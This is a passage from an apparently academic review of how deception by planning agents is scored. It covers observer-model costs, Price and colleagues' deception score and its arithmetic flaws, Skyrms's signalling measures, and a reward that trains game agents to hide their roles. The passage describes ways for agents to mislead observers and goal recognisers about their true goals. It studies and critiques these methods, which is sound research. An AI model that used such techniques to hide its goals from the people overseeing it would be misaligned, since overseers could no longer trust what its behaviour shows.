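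Because the score is an expected total, it also applies to an agent that chooses at random. For example, an agent might toss a coin to decide which side to climb on. Half the time it takes Route C, at a cost of 9.3, and half the time it takes a revealing path on the other side, at a cost of 17.6. The expected cost is 13.5, worse than Route B's 12.1. But against an observer who knows about the coin, tossing it is as good as taking Route B. The linear program can't represent this benefit of unpredictability, because it fixes the observer's beliefs in each state before it chooses the policy.

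Savas and colleagues also let the designer discount the cost of a state according to how many steps it is from the start. This lowers the cost of distant states, which encourages longer detours. With a factor of 0.8 per step, the exaggeration totals on the grid become 7.2 for Route A, 4.8 for Route B and 3.0 for Route C. Route C's advantage over Route B grows from 23 to 37 per cent, although neither the routes nor the observer's beliefs have changed. The discount therefore adjusts the planner's behaviour and does not measure anything about the observer.

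The program can include deadlines as constraints. In an example based on traffic data from Manhattan, Savas and colleagues required the agent to arrive on time with a probability of at least 0.8. The agent took a shortest route to its true goal when it had 30 minutes, but when it had 40, it first pretended to head for the decoy. One could not tell from the total cost alone how much time this deception needed.

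*Deceptive Planning for Resource Allocation* (Chen, Savas, Topcu and colleagues, 2022) later replaced the observer's probabilities with a statistical distance. It concerns a team of agents that splits up among several places. The exaggeration score is the average logarithm of the ratio of the probability of the team's paths under the policy expected for a decoy to their probability under the policy expected for the true goal.

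For a single agent on the grid, with the shared observer, this logarithm depends only on the agent's horizontal position. After five steps, it is −4 on Route A, 0 on Route B and 3 on Route C. At the end, it is −4 on all three, because they finish at the same place. The score can distinguish the routes only if the analyst stops counting before the end. Chen and colleagues stop early too, but they do it to keep the score from becoming infinite. They limit the deceptive phase to a fixed number of steps, then send the team to its goals by the shortest paths.

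### When deception becomes impossible

As α grows, the observer expects more random behaviour, so a detour becomes weaker evidence about the agent's goal. In the limit, the probability the observer assigns to each goal never changes, whatever the agent does. The agent therefore can't mislead the observer, but it also needs no effort to hide its goal.

With two equally likely goals, every state then has an exaggeration cost of 1, so the total equals the number of steps. The policy with the lowest total goes straight to the true goal. The next table repeats the exaggeration totals for observers with different values of b, where an observer with b = 0 learns nothing.

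| b | Route A | Route B | Route C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 16.0 |
| 0.1 | 12.9 | 10.6 | 14.0 |
| 0.5 | 17.9 | 12.1 | 9.3 |
| 1 | 18.7 | 12.7 | 8.3 |

Route C is the most deceptive route if b is above about 0.26, and Route B is the most deceptive below that. The agent's movements are the same in every row, so a total cost is meaningful only if the analyst specifies the observer. An agent that chose Route C for an observer with b = 0.5, but met one with b = 0.1, would have made a six-step detour and scored worse than on Route A, the direct route. By contrast, each route's score under Masters and Sardina's extent is the same for any b above zero.

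Savas and colleagues demonstrated the same dependence on a small map with obstacles, where each step cost 10. When α was at most 1, the agent could deceive the observer just by avoiding cells on the shortest paths to its true goal, because the observer expected it to visit only those cells. When α was 5 or 6, the agent had to move closer to the decoy to be convincing. When α was 20 or more, it stopped trying to deceive the observer and took a shortest path to its true goal.

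With the higher of these values, the observer may expect an agent that never arrives. Chen and colleagues point out that if α is too large, the expected agent gains more from wandering than it loses in travel costs. They prove that this can't happen if each action costs at least α times the natural logarithm of the number of available actions. With four actions and a step cost of 10, α can be as high as 7.2. Above this, Savas and colleagues rely on the observer's discount factor to keep the calculation finite. The shared observer, with a step cost of 1 and an α of 2, would also violate the condition if it took every possible route into account. It avoids this by considering only the lowest-cost routes, which is one reason the totals for the grid are approximate.

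Savas and colleagues assume that the agent knows both α and the costs by which the observer judges efficiency. They suggest learning the costs from demonstrations if the observer cooperates, but an observer planning an ambush is unlikely to cooperate. They leave the sensitivity of their strategies to errors in the observer model for future work. Cao and colleagues add that most planners of this kind also assume an observer who never learns from earlier encounters. An observer who can intervene causes a further difficulty. In *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions*, Suttle, Milzman and colleagues (2025) found that the two costs sometimes produced plain shortest paths and sometimes detours towards goals that the observer could not obstruct.

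### Tests with human observers

Savas and colleagues compared their planner with earlier ones in two online studies. They tested only exaggerated paths, because Dragan and colleagues had found that these mislead people more than ambiguous ones. The studies therefore provide no evidence about the ambiguity cost.

The first study used a nine-by-nine grid with obstacles and two goals far apart. Each of the 320 participants saw part of one path, which came from one of four methods: the new planner, Dragan and colleagues' method, Masters and Sardina's simple method of visiting the decoy first, or a shortest-path planner. The path stopped after 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent of its length, which made 16 groups of 20 people. Participants named the goal they thought the agent was heading for and rated their confidence on a five-point scale.

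The new planner and the visit to the decoy both misled significantly more people than the other two methods. People who saw the new planner's path were wrong about ten times as often as those who saw the shortest path, and twice as often as those who saw the path from Dragan and colleagues' method. That path revealed the true goal after the first quarter, while the new planner's path and the visit to the decoy still misled people at the halfway point. This fits the expectation that Dragan and colleagues' method, a local search, would do badly among obstacles, particularly because Savas and colleagues started it from the shortest path.

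The published version appears to misreport the overall statistics for the first study. A test with 320 people in 16 groups should have 304 degrees of freedom for error, but the paper gives 228, which is correct for the second study's 240 people in 12 groups. The figures were probably copied from that study. The separate comparisons between methods and the plotted averages still support the ranking, but the overall statistics should not be cited as results of the first study.

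The second study used a map with four goals and compared three methods at four stopping points. Masters and Sardina's method chose the decoy nearest to the true goal. On this map that decoy was on the way there, so the method produced the shortest path. Unsurprisingly, the new planner misled significantly more people than this method did. The result shows that this rule for choosing a decoy can fail badly, but not that visiting a well-chosen decoy is a poor strategy.

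The new planner and Dragan and colleagues' method didn't differ significantly in how often people's first guess was wrong or in how confident people were. Participants also named the goal they considered second most likely. When Savas and colleagues counted people as deceived only if both guesses were wrong, the new planner was significantly better. The error rate hardly changed for the new planner but fell for the other methods.

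Some fall is normal with this stricter measure, because someone guessing at random among four goals is wrong 75 per cent of the time with one guess but only 50 per cent with two. Even so, many people who saw the path from Dragan and colleagues' method must have kept the true goal as their second choice. This matters little if the observer can guard only one place, but a lot if it can guard two. A score based only on the most likely goal would not show whether the true goal came second.

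These studies compare planning methods by how often people make mistakes, but they don't establish that one score measures deception better than another. The planners differed in both search method and objective, so a planner with a good objective may still produce a poor path because its search is weak. To compare the scores, researchers would need to apply each one to the same paths and check which best predicted people's errors. It would also help to show each path for the same length of time. People who stopped at the same percentage of a path had not necessarily watched for equally long, because half of a long detour takes more time than half of a direct route.

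Chen and colleagues tested both ambiguity and exaggeration in a separate study that also recruited 320 people. Participants saw five sample paths for a team and guessed which two goals it would divide itself between. Both strategies misled people, exaggeration more so, and telling participants about the deception had no consistent effect. People also tended to favour goals near the start, even when they saw a mirror image of the map, which was used to rule out a preference for one side of the screen. The observer model doesn't include this preference for nearby goals, so a distant decoy's score may overstate how convincing it is.

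## Deceptive plans in general: counting actions that lead away from the goal

Most measures of deceptive movement need a map, a model of the observer's beliefs, or both. Price and colleagues wanted a score for any problem in classical planning, where the agent knows the current state exactly and every action has a fixed, predictable effect. A state is a set of facts, such as which block is on top of which, and an action changes some of those facts. Stacking blocks, delivering packages, and moving around a grid all fit this description.

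They left out the observer model because an agent often doesn't know how an observer will interpret its actions. Their measure needs only the lowest cost of reaching the true goal from each state the agent visits.

### Three numbers for a plan

Price and colleagues define an action as truthful if some lowest-cost plan from the current state to the true goal begins with it, and as deceptive otherwise. Equivalently, a truthful action brings the agent closer to its goal by exactly as much as the action costs. This definition does not depend on the decoy goals, unlike Masters and Sardina's earlier one, in which whether a step is truthful depends on how probable the true goal looks compared with the decoys.

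The test evaluates each action from the agent's current state. If an agent makes one wrong move and then takes the best route from there, its plan contains one deceptive action, however long the recovery takes.

A plan then has a deceptive quantity and a deception cost:

deceptive quantity = (number of deceptive actions) / (number of actions in the plan)

deception cost = (cost of the plan − cheapest cost from the start to the true goal) / (cost of the plan)

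The deception score is the first divided by the second:

deception score = deceptive quantity / deception cost.

If a plan has the lowest possible cost, all its actions are truthful and the formula would divide zero by zero, so Price and colleagues set the score to 0. They intend the score to measure how much deception an agent achieves relative to the cost it incurs.

In the main example, a robot on a grid has to collect coloured keys to open padlocks of the same colour. Its true goal requires four of the five keys, and the shortest plan has 24 actions. To mislead an observer, the robot can use landmarks, which are facts that must become true at some point in every plan for a goal. Here the landmarks are the keys. The robot first goes to the decoy goal that shares the most keys with its true goal, then to the true goal. This plan has 48 actions, of which 14 are deceptive. Its deceptive quantity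 is 0.29 (14/48), its deception cost is 0.5 (24/48), and its score is 0.58.

The other landmark methods only change the order in which the robot collects keys or add one it doesn't need:

| Plan | Actions | Deceptive actions | Quantity | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the decoy, then to the true goal | 48 | 14 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Collect the keys shared with the decoy first | 30 | 4 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
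| Collect the shared keys, then the decoy's other key, then the true goal's | 36 | 7 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Collect the keys that most goals require first | 34 | 6 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.60 |

The plan with the fewest deceptive actions has the highest score. Price and colleagues conclude that it gives more deception for less cost, but a little algebra shows that the score leaves out the amount of deception altogether. When every action costs 1, the length of the plan is the denominator of both fractions, so it cancels:

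deception score = (number of deceptive actions) / (number of extra actions).

The robot that visits the decoy takes 24 extra actions for 14 deceptive ones, or about 1.7 extra actions per deceptive action. The robot that collects shared keys first takes 6 extra actions for 4 deceptive ones, or 1.5 per deceptive action. The score is the reciprocal of this ratio, the number of deceptive actions per extra action. A plan with ten times as many of both would have the same score, although it might mislead an observer for far longer.

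### Why every detour on a grid scores 0.5

If the cells of an ordinary grid are coloured like a chessboard, each step takes the agent to a cell of the other colour. Each step therefore changes the agent's shortest distance to the true goal by exactly 1. A step that shortens this distance is truthful, and a step that lengthens it is deceptive.

Suppose a path has t truthful steps and d deceptive ones, and the shortest path has length L. The agent ends up at its goal, so t − d = L. The path therefore has t + d = L + 2d steps, which is 2d more than necessary, and

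deception score = d / 2d = 0.5.

Each step away from the goal adds two steps to the path, the step itself and another to undo it. This is true even on a grid with walls, as long as the agent can always go back the way it came. Every path on such a grid therefore scores 0 if it is a shortest path and 0.5 otherwise.

The next table applies the definitions to the shared example. It also includes the padded versions of Routes A and C, which add ten round trips between two neighbouring cells, and a path that goes three columns past the true goal's column and comes back. The table's last column counts the steps after which the model observer does not rate the true goal as more probable than every other goal.

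| Route | Steps | Deceptive actions | Quantity | Cost | Score | Steps at which the observer does not favour the true goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| C | 16 | 3 | 0.19 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 12 |
| C with ten round trips beside the decoy | 36 | 13 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.5 | 32 |
| A with ten round trips at the start | 30 | 10 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 20 |
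| 7 right, 6 up, 3 left | 16 | 3 | 0.19 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0 |

Route C's only deceptive actions are its three steps to the left. While the agent climbs six rows towards the decoy, the observer gives the true goal a probability of only 0.047. But each step of the climb also brings the agent closer to its true goal, so all six count as truthful.

The path in the last row has the same three numbers as Route C but the opposite effect. The observer is 98 per cent sure of the true goal after four steps and stays that sure. Dragan and Srinivasa used this kind of overshoot to make a robot's goal *easier* to recognize. The definition can't distinguish the two paths because it measures movement away from the true goal but not what that movement suggests to the observer.

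On a grid, deceptive quantity varies between detours, but it always equals half the deception cost, so it rises with the length of the path whatever the agent does with the extra steps. If the agent paces up and down at the start of Route A, that route has a higher deceptive quantity than Route C. With enough pacing, the deceptive quantity of any route approaches 0.5.

The constant score also depends on all steps having the same cost. If we split only the first three steps of Route C in half each, the route would have 6 deceptive actions out of 19. Its deception cost would still be 0.375, so its score would rise to 0.84, even though the agent would travel the same line at the same cost.

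Scores can exceed 0.5 in the key example because some wasted actions don't have to be undone. Picking up a key that the robot doesn't need takes one action but leaves the robot no further from its goal. If every deceptive action in the 48-action plan wasted either one action or two, four of them wasted one and ten wasted two. Where an agent can't go back, as on a one-way road, a single wrong move can waste many actions, and the score can fall well below 0.5. With unit costs, the score can't exceed 1 because every deceptive action wastes at least one action.

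Another of Price and colleagues' examples contains a misprint. It uses plans that pass through centroids, which are states with the lowest average cost to a set of goals. The cheapest plan in this grid example costs 6, and they give three centroid plans one deceptive action each, a deception cost of 0.25, a deceptive quantity of 0.2 and a score of 0.8. A deception cost of 0.25 means that the cheapest cost is three quarters of the plan's cost, so each plan costs 8. One deceptive action out of 8 gives a quantity of 0.125 and a score of 0.5. A quantity of 0.2 would require a plan with five actions, which is fewer than the minimum of six. They correctly give a score of 0.5 to another grid example, which has 2 deceptive actions in a plan of cost 10.

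### The test with two recognisers

Price and colleagues tested 13 ways of producing deceptive plans in three domains, using ten problems in each and three possible goals per problem. In blocks world, a robot hand stacks lettered blocks to spell a word. In logistics, trucks and planes move packages between locations. The third domain was a grid that could include keys and padlocks.

The baseline method visits the decoy nearest to the true goal first. Four methods use landmarks. The other eight first go to a state chosen for its position among the goals, such as a centroid or a minimum covering state, which minimizes the cost of reaching the farthest goal. Some versions leave the true goal out of this calculation to draw the observer's attention away from it.

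No people took part. Two goal recognition programs watched the plans instead, one action at a time. The first, Mirroring, compares costs by division, as Vered and Kaminka (2017), in *Heuristic Online Goal Recognition in Continuous Domains*, explain. It gives each goal the score

(cheapest cost from the start to the goal) / (cheapest cost of reaching the goal via everything observed so far).

A goal scores 1 if the actions so far could be the start of an optimal plan for it, and less if they include a detour. The ratio favours distant goals more than the cost difference does. A detour of 5 units lowers the score to 0.67 for a goal 10 units away but only to 0.86 for a goal 30 units away, whereas the cost difference is the same for both.

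The other program, from *Towards Online Goal Recognition Combining Goal Mirroring and Landmarks* (Vered, Pereira and colleagues, 2018), adds landmarks to Mirroring. It uses the landmarks to discard goals that the agent's progress makes unlikely. This saves computing time, but the program can discard the correct goal.

Price and colleagues recorded the share of each plan for which the recogniser did not rank the true goal first. The table gives averages for selected methods. The "midpoint first" method goes to a minimum covering state for just two goals, the true one and the one nearest the start.

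| Domain | Method | Plan cost | Quantity | Score | Not first: Mirroring | Not first: Mirroring with landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Cheapest plan | 6.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| Grid | Decoy first | 14.0 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Grid | Midpoint first | 8.2 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Blocks world | Cheapest plan | 8.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Blocks world | Decoy first | 17.7 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
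| Logistics | Cheapest plan | 13.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Logistics | Decoy first | 21.3 | 0.27 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Logistics | Midpoint first | 16.0 | 0.13 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Logistics | Centroid first | 16.7 | 0.12 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.41 |

The grid results agree with the derivation. No average score exceeds 0.50, and all are multiples of 0.05, as they must be if each of ten plans scores either 0 or 0.5. An average of 0.40 therefore means that eight of the ten plans included a detour, but it does not measure how long the detours were or where they led. The scores also suggest that keys mattered little in the test problems, since a wasted key would have pushed some scores above 0.5.

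(Dividing the average quantity by the average deception cost does not reproduce these scores. The published deception costs match a calculation from the average plan costs, and a ratio of averages is generally different from an average of ratios.)

The same argument nearly holds in blocks world. Every action either fills the robot's hand or empties it, and the robot can undo any action with the next one. A deceptive plan therefore scores exactly 0.5 unless it ends with the hand full and the shortest plan ends with it empty, or vice versa. Only two methods averaged more than 0.50, at 0.52 each, and only those two took an odd total number of extra actions across the ten problems.

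Logistics produced the highest scores, between 0.53 and 0.85, and Price and colleagues single out the midpoint and centroid methods as the best performers there. The scores are more likely high because mistakes waste few actions in this domain than because of the methods. In the standard version of the problem, a truck can drive directly between any two places in a city, so a truck at the wrong address is often still one drive from the right one. Going to the wrong address then wastes one action instead of two.

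The high-scoring logistics plans did not especially mislead the recognisers. Plans via the centroid of all three goals scored 0.81 but misled both recognisers hardly more than the lowest-cost plan did. Plans that visited the decoy first scored only 0.72, yet they kept the true goal from ranking first for about nine tenths of the plan. Across all 13 methods in logistics, Mirroring's failures have a correlation of about 0.24 with the average score and about 0.86 with deceptive quantity. Dividing by cost evidently removed most of the information about whether a plan would mislead Mirroring.

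Price and colleagues also report a clear tendency for higher-cost plans to be more deceptive in every domain. This is an empirical finding for the recognisers, but for deceptive quantity on the grid it follows from arithmetic, because each deceptive step adds two steps to the path.

The row for the shortest plan on the grid poses the biggest problem for the score. The plan has no deceptive actions, so its quantity and score are both 0, yet Mirroring failed to rank the true goal first for 72 per cent of it. Going to the decoy first raised that figure only to 92 per cent and more than doubled the length of the plan. Most of Mirroring's difficulty therefore arose without lengthening the plan or using any actions that count as deceptive under the definition.

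The formula for Mirroring suggests why. On an optimal plan, the true goal always has a ratio of 1, the highest possible. If the program's calculations are exact, a decoy can at most tie with the true goal. The 72 per cent would then consist entirely of ties, in which the plan so far is an equally good start towards two or three goals. On the shared grid, the two goals tie in this way for the first six steps of Route B, or 60 per cent of it, but never on Route A.

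An agent can thus achieve much of the deception by choosing the right optimal plan, and the midpoint method's results seem to confirm this. Its average score on the grid was 0.10, so eight of its ten plans were shortest paths. Mirroring still failed on 85 per cent of the average plan, a higher share than for several methods with scores three or four times as high.

The same optimal plans defeated the version with landmarks for only 31 per cent of their length. A measure that ignores the observer gives a plan the same score for every observer, so it can't account for this difference.

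### Whether ambiguity deceives

Price and colleagues hold that an ambiguous action is essentially truthful, because the observer still correctly believes that the true goal is one of the possibilities. On this view, the agent on Route B may confuse the observer during its first six steps but does not deceive them, so a tie is not a failure of the score.

Peta Masters, a co-author, had taken the opposite view in earlier work. Masters and Sardina count ties as deceptive, and Liu and colleagues, who also include Masters, treat ambiguity as dissimulation, a form of deception. Their ambiguous agent takes whichever action leaves an observer most uncertain, choosing only from actions that don't take it further from its true goal. It ignores a decoy once its next move would lead away from that decoy. People watching their deceptive agents identified the true destination less reliably than people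 watching an honest one.

Military writers also count creating ambiguity as deception, because it affects the enemy's decisions. According to a US Army manual quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, deception that increases ambiguity can delay a decision, paralyse operations or lead the enemy to place its forces far from the real operation. War on the Rocks, an online magazine about strategy, uses Donald Daniel and Katherine Herbig's distinction between A-type deception, which increases ambiguity, and M-type deception, which reduces it and makes the enemy "very certain and very wrong."

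Some planning researchers avoid the dispute by using another term. Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018), in *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments*, write about goal obfuscation. They call a plan k-ambiguous if everything the observer has seen by the end is consistent with at least k goals. Their observer has only a partial view and may know, for example, that a robot has picked up a block from the table but not which block. On the shared grid, the observer sees everything, including where the agent stops, so no finished plan is ambiguous in this sense.

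Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, treat obfuscation as the broader category. A deceptive plan always obfuscates the goal, they argue, but it need not make a decoy look likelier than the true goal. They also swap the usual meanings of simulation and dissimulation. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) is closer to Price and colleagues because it treats deception as something a robot can do in addition to obfuscation. It also notes that deception is hard to produce when the observer sees everything, because a fully deceptive plan would have to end at the decoy, but the robot still has to reach its true goal.

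The disagreement is partly about what to compare the observer's belief with. The belief on Route B is accurate given the facts available at the time, but poor compared with what the observer would have learned on Route A, where the true goal is almost certain by step 4. But Route B is also a shortest path, and an observer has no particular right to expect a more informative one. Calling Route B deceptive because of this comparison requires either evidence that the agent chose it for its ambiguity or a standard for how much an ordinary path should reveal.

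Whether a decoy or an ambiguous strategy harms the observer more varies with the layout. In tests by Yammanuru and colleagues, a decoy strategy worked very well when the goals lay in opposite directions, and at one stage the observer was almost 100 per cent sure of the wrong goal. In another layout, the ambiguous strategy did better because it kept the robot entirely out of the observer's view. A score that always gives ambiguity zero would therefore be a poor guide for someone defending against ambiguous strategies.

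Even if Price and colleagues are right about ambiguity, their definition doesn't match their argument. In Liu and colleagues' Paris example, the driver takes a road that is not the best route to any of the three possible destinations. The observer correctly believes that the true destination is one of the three, so by the argument they haven't been fooled. But the definition counts taking that road as deceptive, because no optimal plan begins with it. On the grid, a step straight down from (0,0) also counts as deceptive, although it leaves the two goals tied. The opposite mismatch occurs on Route C, where six steps count as truthful even though the observer is confident during them that the decoy is the goal.

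The measure of the recognisers' failures raises the same problem. Price and colleagues describe it as the share of a plan for which the recogniser was deceived, but they give no rule for ties. If the 0.72 consists of ties, their table includes a score in which ambiguity counts as honest alongside a test in which it counts as deception.

It would fit the argument better to count the steps at which the observer thinks some decoy *strictly* more probable than the true goal. This count is 0 for Routes A and B, 11 of 16 for Route C, and 0 for the path that overshoots the true goal's column. But it would again require the model of the observer that the definition was meant to avoid.

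## Signals and hidden roles: how far each action moves a belief

Price and colleagues tried to score deception without a model of the observer. An older measure, from the study of signalling, is just the change in what an observer should believe. The philosopher Brian Skyrms set it out in his book *Signals* (2010) for single signals, such as a firefly's flash or a monkey's alarm call. In 2022, computer scientists used the same quantity with its sign reversed to train agents that have to hide which team they are on.

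### The information in a signal

Skyrms worked with sender–receiver games, which the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1969. The sender sees which state the world is in and sends a signal. The receiver sees only the signal, then chooses an act that affects them both. A signal M carries information about a state S if S is more or less probable given M than it was before:

information in M about S = log₂ [P(S | M) / P(S)].

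A signal that doubles a state's probability carries 1 bit in favour of that state, and one that halves it carries −1 bit. The signal's full content is a list of these numbers, one for each state. Skyrms wanted the theory to cover even bacteria, so it doesn't require the sender to have intentions or the receiver to have a mind.

Skyrms calls a signal misleading if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. He calls a misleading signal deceptive if the sender sends it systematically and benefits at the receiver's expense.

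Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, illustrate one of Skyrms's main examples with an imaginary animal. Its females come in three equally common types, and a male who meets one has to choose where to mate. The table gives the female's payoff, then the male's.

| Type of female | On land | In the water | On the beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
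| Amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| Aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

Suppose terrestrial and amphibious females send the same signal and aquatic females send another. After the shared signal, the male gives each of the first two types a probability of 1/2, so he does best by going to the beach. Each probability has risen from 1/3, a gain of 0.58 bits. The female is only one of those types, so the signal has also raised the probability of a type she is not, which makes it misleading by Skyrms's definition. It is also deceptive, because she gets 10 instead of the 2 she would get if he knew her type, and he gets 8 instead of 10. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone, so the arrangement can last.

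### What makes a signal misleading

Godfrey-Smith (2012), in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, objects that the shared signal is true because it means "terrestrial or amphibious", and a sender who says less than she knows has not deceived anyone. Fallis and Lewis make the same point with a ball hidden under one of three cups. If you lift the third cup and find nothing, the probability for each of the other cups rises from 1/3 to 1/2. One of those two is empty, so Skyrms's definition implies that you have been misled, even though you have learned that the third cup is empty.

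In their next example, which matters more for sequences, the first of three equally likely states is the true one. One signal changes the probabilities to 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5, and a second changes them to 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Each signal raises the probability of a false state, so each is misleading by Skyrms's definition. But together they raise the probability of the true state and lower both of the others. Counting misleading signals would give this sequence a bad score even though it leaves the receiver better informed.

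Fallis and Lewis propose instead that a signal misleads if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate as a whole. They measure accuracy with a scoring rule, a formula that compares a set of probabilities with the truth. The logarithmic rule uses only the logarithm of the true state's probability. The Brier rule adds the squared errors for all the states, so a lower score is better. The next table lists the true state first in each set of probabilities.

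| Before | After | Change in log of the true state's probability | Brier error before | Brier error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | +0.41 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.30, 0.70, 0 | −0.11 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| 0.40, 0.60, 0 | 0.38, 0.31, 0.31 | −0.05 | 0.72 | 0.58 |

Neither rule counts the first row, the empty cup, as misleading, and both count the second row as misleading. They disagree on the third row. There, the true state has become slightly less probable, but the receiver no longer puts most of the probability on a single false state, and the Brier rule gives more weight to that improvement. Fallis and Lewis don't choose between the rules, because the rules agree on all their examples. The rules always agree when there are two possible goals, since any probability the true goal loses goes to the decoy. If a convoy has five possible destinations, the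 choice of rule could decide whether a turn counts as misleading.

The firefly is a harder case for any measure of this kind. Females of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flash of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males who respond. Suppose a male has a 20 per cent chance of being near a *Photinus* female and a 5 per cent chance of being near a *Photuris* female, and that both always flash and nothing else does. After he sees a flash, the probabilities rise to 80 and 20 per cent. If the female is a *Photuris*, the flash has made the truth four times as probable, so it carries 2 bits of information in favour of the correct answer even though it lures the male to a predator.

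Fallis and Lewis at first accepted that an established mimic is sneaky but does not deceive. On that view, the flash was misleading only when the mimicry was new and males had not adjusted to it. Fallis and Lewis later changed their minds, and *Animal deception and the content of signals* gives a new account of a signal's content under which mimicry does mislead the receiver.

Godfrey-Smith had suggested another solution, which is to distinguish uses that keep a signal going from uses that would undermine it if they became more common. In a related approach, Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, define a signal's "functional content" as the states that explain why both sides keep using it. A male gains from responding only when the female is a *Photinus*, so that is what the flash means, and a *Photuris* that flashes sends a false signal. This works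 for flashes and alarm calls because they have an established use, but a step to the left on a grid has none, so a score for paths has to rely on the observer's probabilities.

### Benefit to the sender

Skyrms also requires that the sender do better than it would if the receiver knew the truth. Fallis and Lewis describe a signal that passes this test because it earns the sender 4 and full disclosure would earn nothing. Sending it still looks like a mistake, since an uninformative signal would earn 12. In another game, a misleading signal earns the sender 5 and its only alternative earns 2, so evolution will make the misleading signal more common. It fails the test because full disclosure would earn 10, even though the sender has no signal that would fully inform the receiver. Fallis and Lewis would also drop the requirement that the receiver loses, since people sometimes deceive others to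 help them.

Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, accepts that a misleading signal that benefits the sender is an important part of deception, but objects to judging signals one at a time. In the mating game, one possible compromise gives each side a payoff halfway between the best and worst it could get from any efficient arrangement. This compromise includes a signal that 70 per cent of terrestrial females and 30 per cent of amphibious females send. When an amphibious female sends it, the male's belief in her true type falls from 1/3 to 0.30. This change, shown in the second row of the table above, benefits her at his expense. Martínez thinks it odd to call this manipulation when the arrangement as a whole is fair to both. The signal's score still correctly measures the change in the male's belief on that occasion, but it doesn't show whether the sender is exploiting the receiver over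 many encounters.

### A reward for hiding a role

By the logarithmic rule, a signal is misleading exactly when it lowers the probability of the true state. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser, 2022) uses the size of that drop as a reward. Its agents play *Rescue the General*, a game inspired by Werewolf and Among Us, in which players must cooperate without knowing who is on their side. In the main version, four blue soldiers know where a general is and must drag the general to the edge of the map, which takes at least two of them. One red soldier must find and kill the general. One green soldier harvests trees and has no stake in what happens to the general. Only the red soldier can see which team nearby soldiers belong to.

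For an action a, the method compares how likely the agent's true role makes that action with how likely the observer thought it was overall:

ρ = π_true(a) / [sum over roles z of π_z(a) × P(z)].

Here π_z(a) is the probability that a soldier with role z would take the action in this situation, and P(z) is the observer's current belief in that role. By Bayes' rule, ρ is the observer's new belief in the true role divided by the old one. This is the ratio in Skyrms's formula. The reward is −log ρ, which is positive when the action makes the true role look less likely. (Aitchison and colleagues call ρ a Bayes factor. That term normally means the ratio of an action's probabilities under two competing hypotheses, whereas the denominator here averages over all the roles, including the true one.)

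Suppose a blue soldier watches a stranger, who is in fact red, and expects the three roles to behave as follows.

| Action | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to a tree | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Search open ground | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Anything else | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Of the five other soldiers, one is red, one is green and three are blue, so the observer starts with probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 for a stranger's color. If the stranger walks to a tree, the observer's overall probability for that action is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.26. The ratio ρ is 0.1/0.26, or 0.38, so the belief that the stranger is red drops from 0.2 to 0.077. With natural logarithms, the red soldier earns 0.96. If the soldier then searches open ground, ρ is 4.33, the belief rises to 0.33, and the soldier loses 1.47.

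In the real game, the red soldier doesn't know what the observer believes or has seen. If it shoots at the general and a nearby blue soldier doesn't know the general is there, the shot reveals much less about its role. Aitchison and colleagues therefore trained a network to predict what every other soldier expects the agent to do in each role. They trained it on the other soldiers' actual predictions, and the agents play without it once training ends.

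Aitchison and colleagues compared four training runs in which red received this bonus with four in which it did not. The bonus made up about a quarter of red's reward. By the end, blue soldiers gave players' true roles an average probability of 0.617 with the bonus and 0.707 without it. The researchers put the average at 0.659 for a player who knew only the team sizes, and conclude that deceptive opponents left the blue team worse informed than if it had seen nothing.

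This conclusion is doubtful. The 95 per cent intervals, 0.617 ± 0.08 and 0.707 ± 0.07, overlap, and the first includes the baseline. The baseline also looks too high. A blue soldier who is certain of its own role and estimates the other five roles from team size would give the true roles an average probability of 0.53. But 0.617 and 0.707 are geometric averages, which give more weight to low values, and the corresponding baseline would be 0.45. If that is right, the blue soldiers still learned a good deal from watching their opponents.

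The difference between the two groups comes from the blue soldiers' own predictions, while the bonus depends on red's estimate of those predictions. The difference is therefore some evidence that the bonus affects real observers and not just red's estimate of them. It may understate the effect, because the average covers every player's role and the bonus rewarded only red for deceiving. If all six soldiers count equally and the whole drop concerns red, the blue soldiers' belief in red's true role fell by more than half.

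Deception raised red's average score only slightly, from −8.71 to −7.21, on a scale where red loses 10 points if the general is rescued. Without the bonus, red did not learn to deceive. The green soldier learned to deceive even though it never received a bonus. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that red was pretending to be green, so green had to avoid looking green to keep blue from attacking it.

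### What the rewards add up to

The red soldier in the example gained 0.96 and then lost 1.47, for a total of −0.51. This is also the logarithm of 0.2/0.33, its observer's first belief divided by the last. The match is exact before rounding, because each reward is the logarithm of the old belief divided by the new one. When the rewards are added, every belief between the first and the last appears once above the line and once below it, and cancels:

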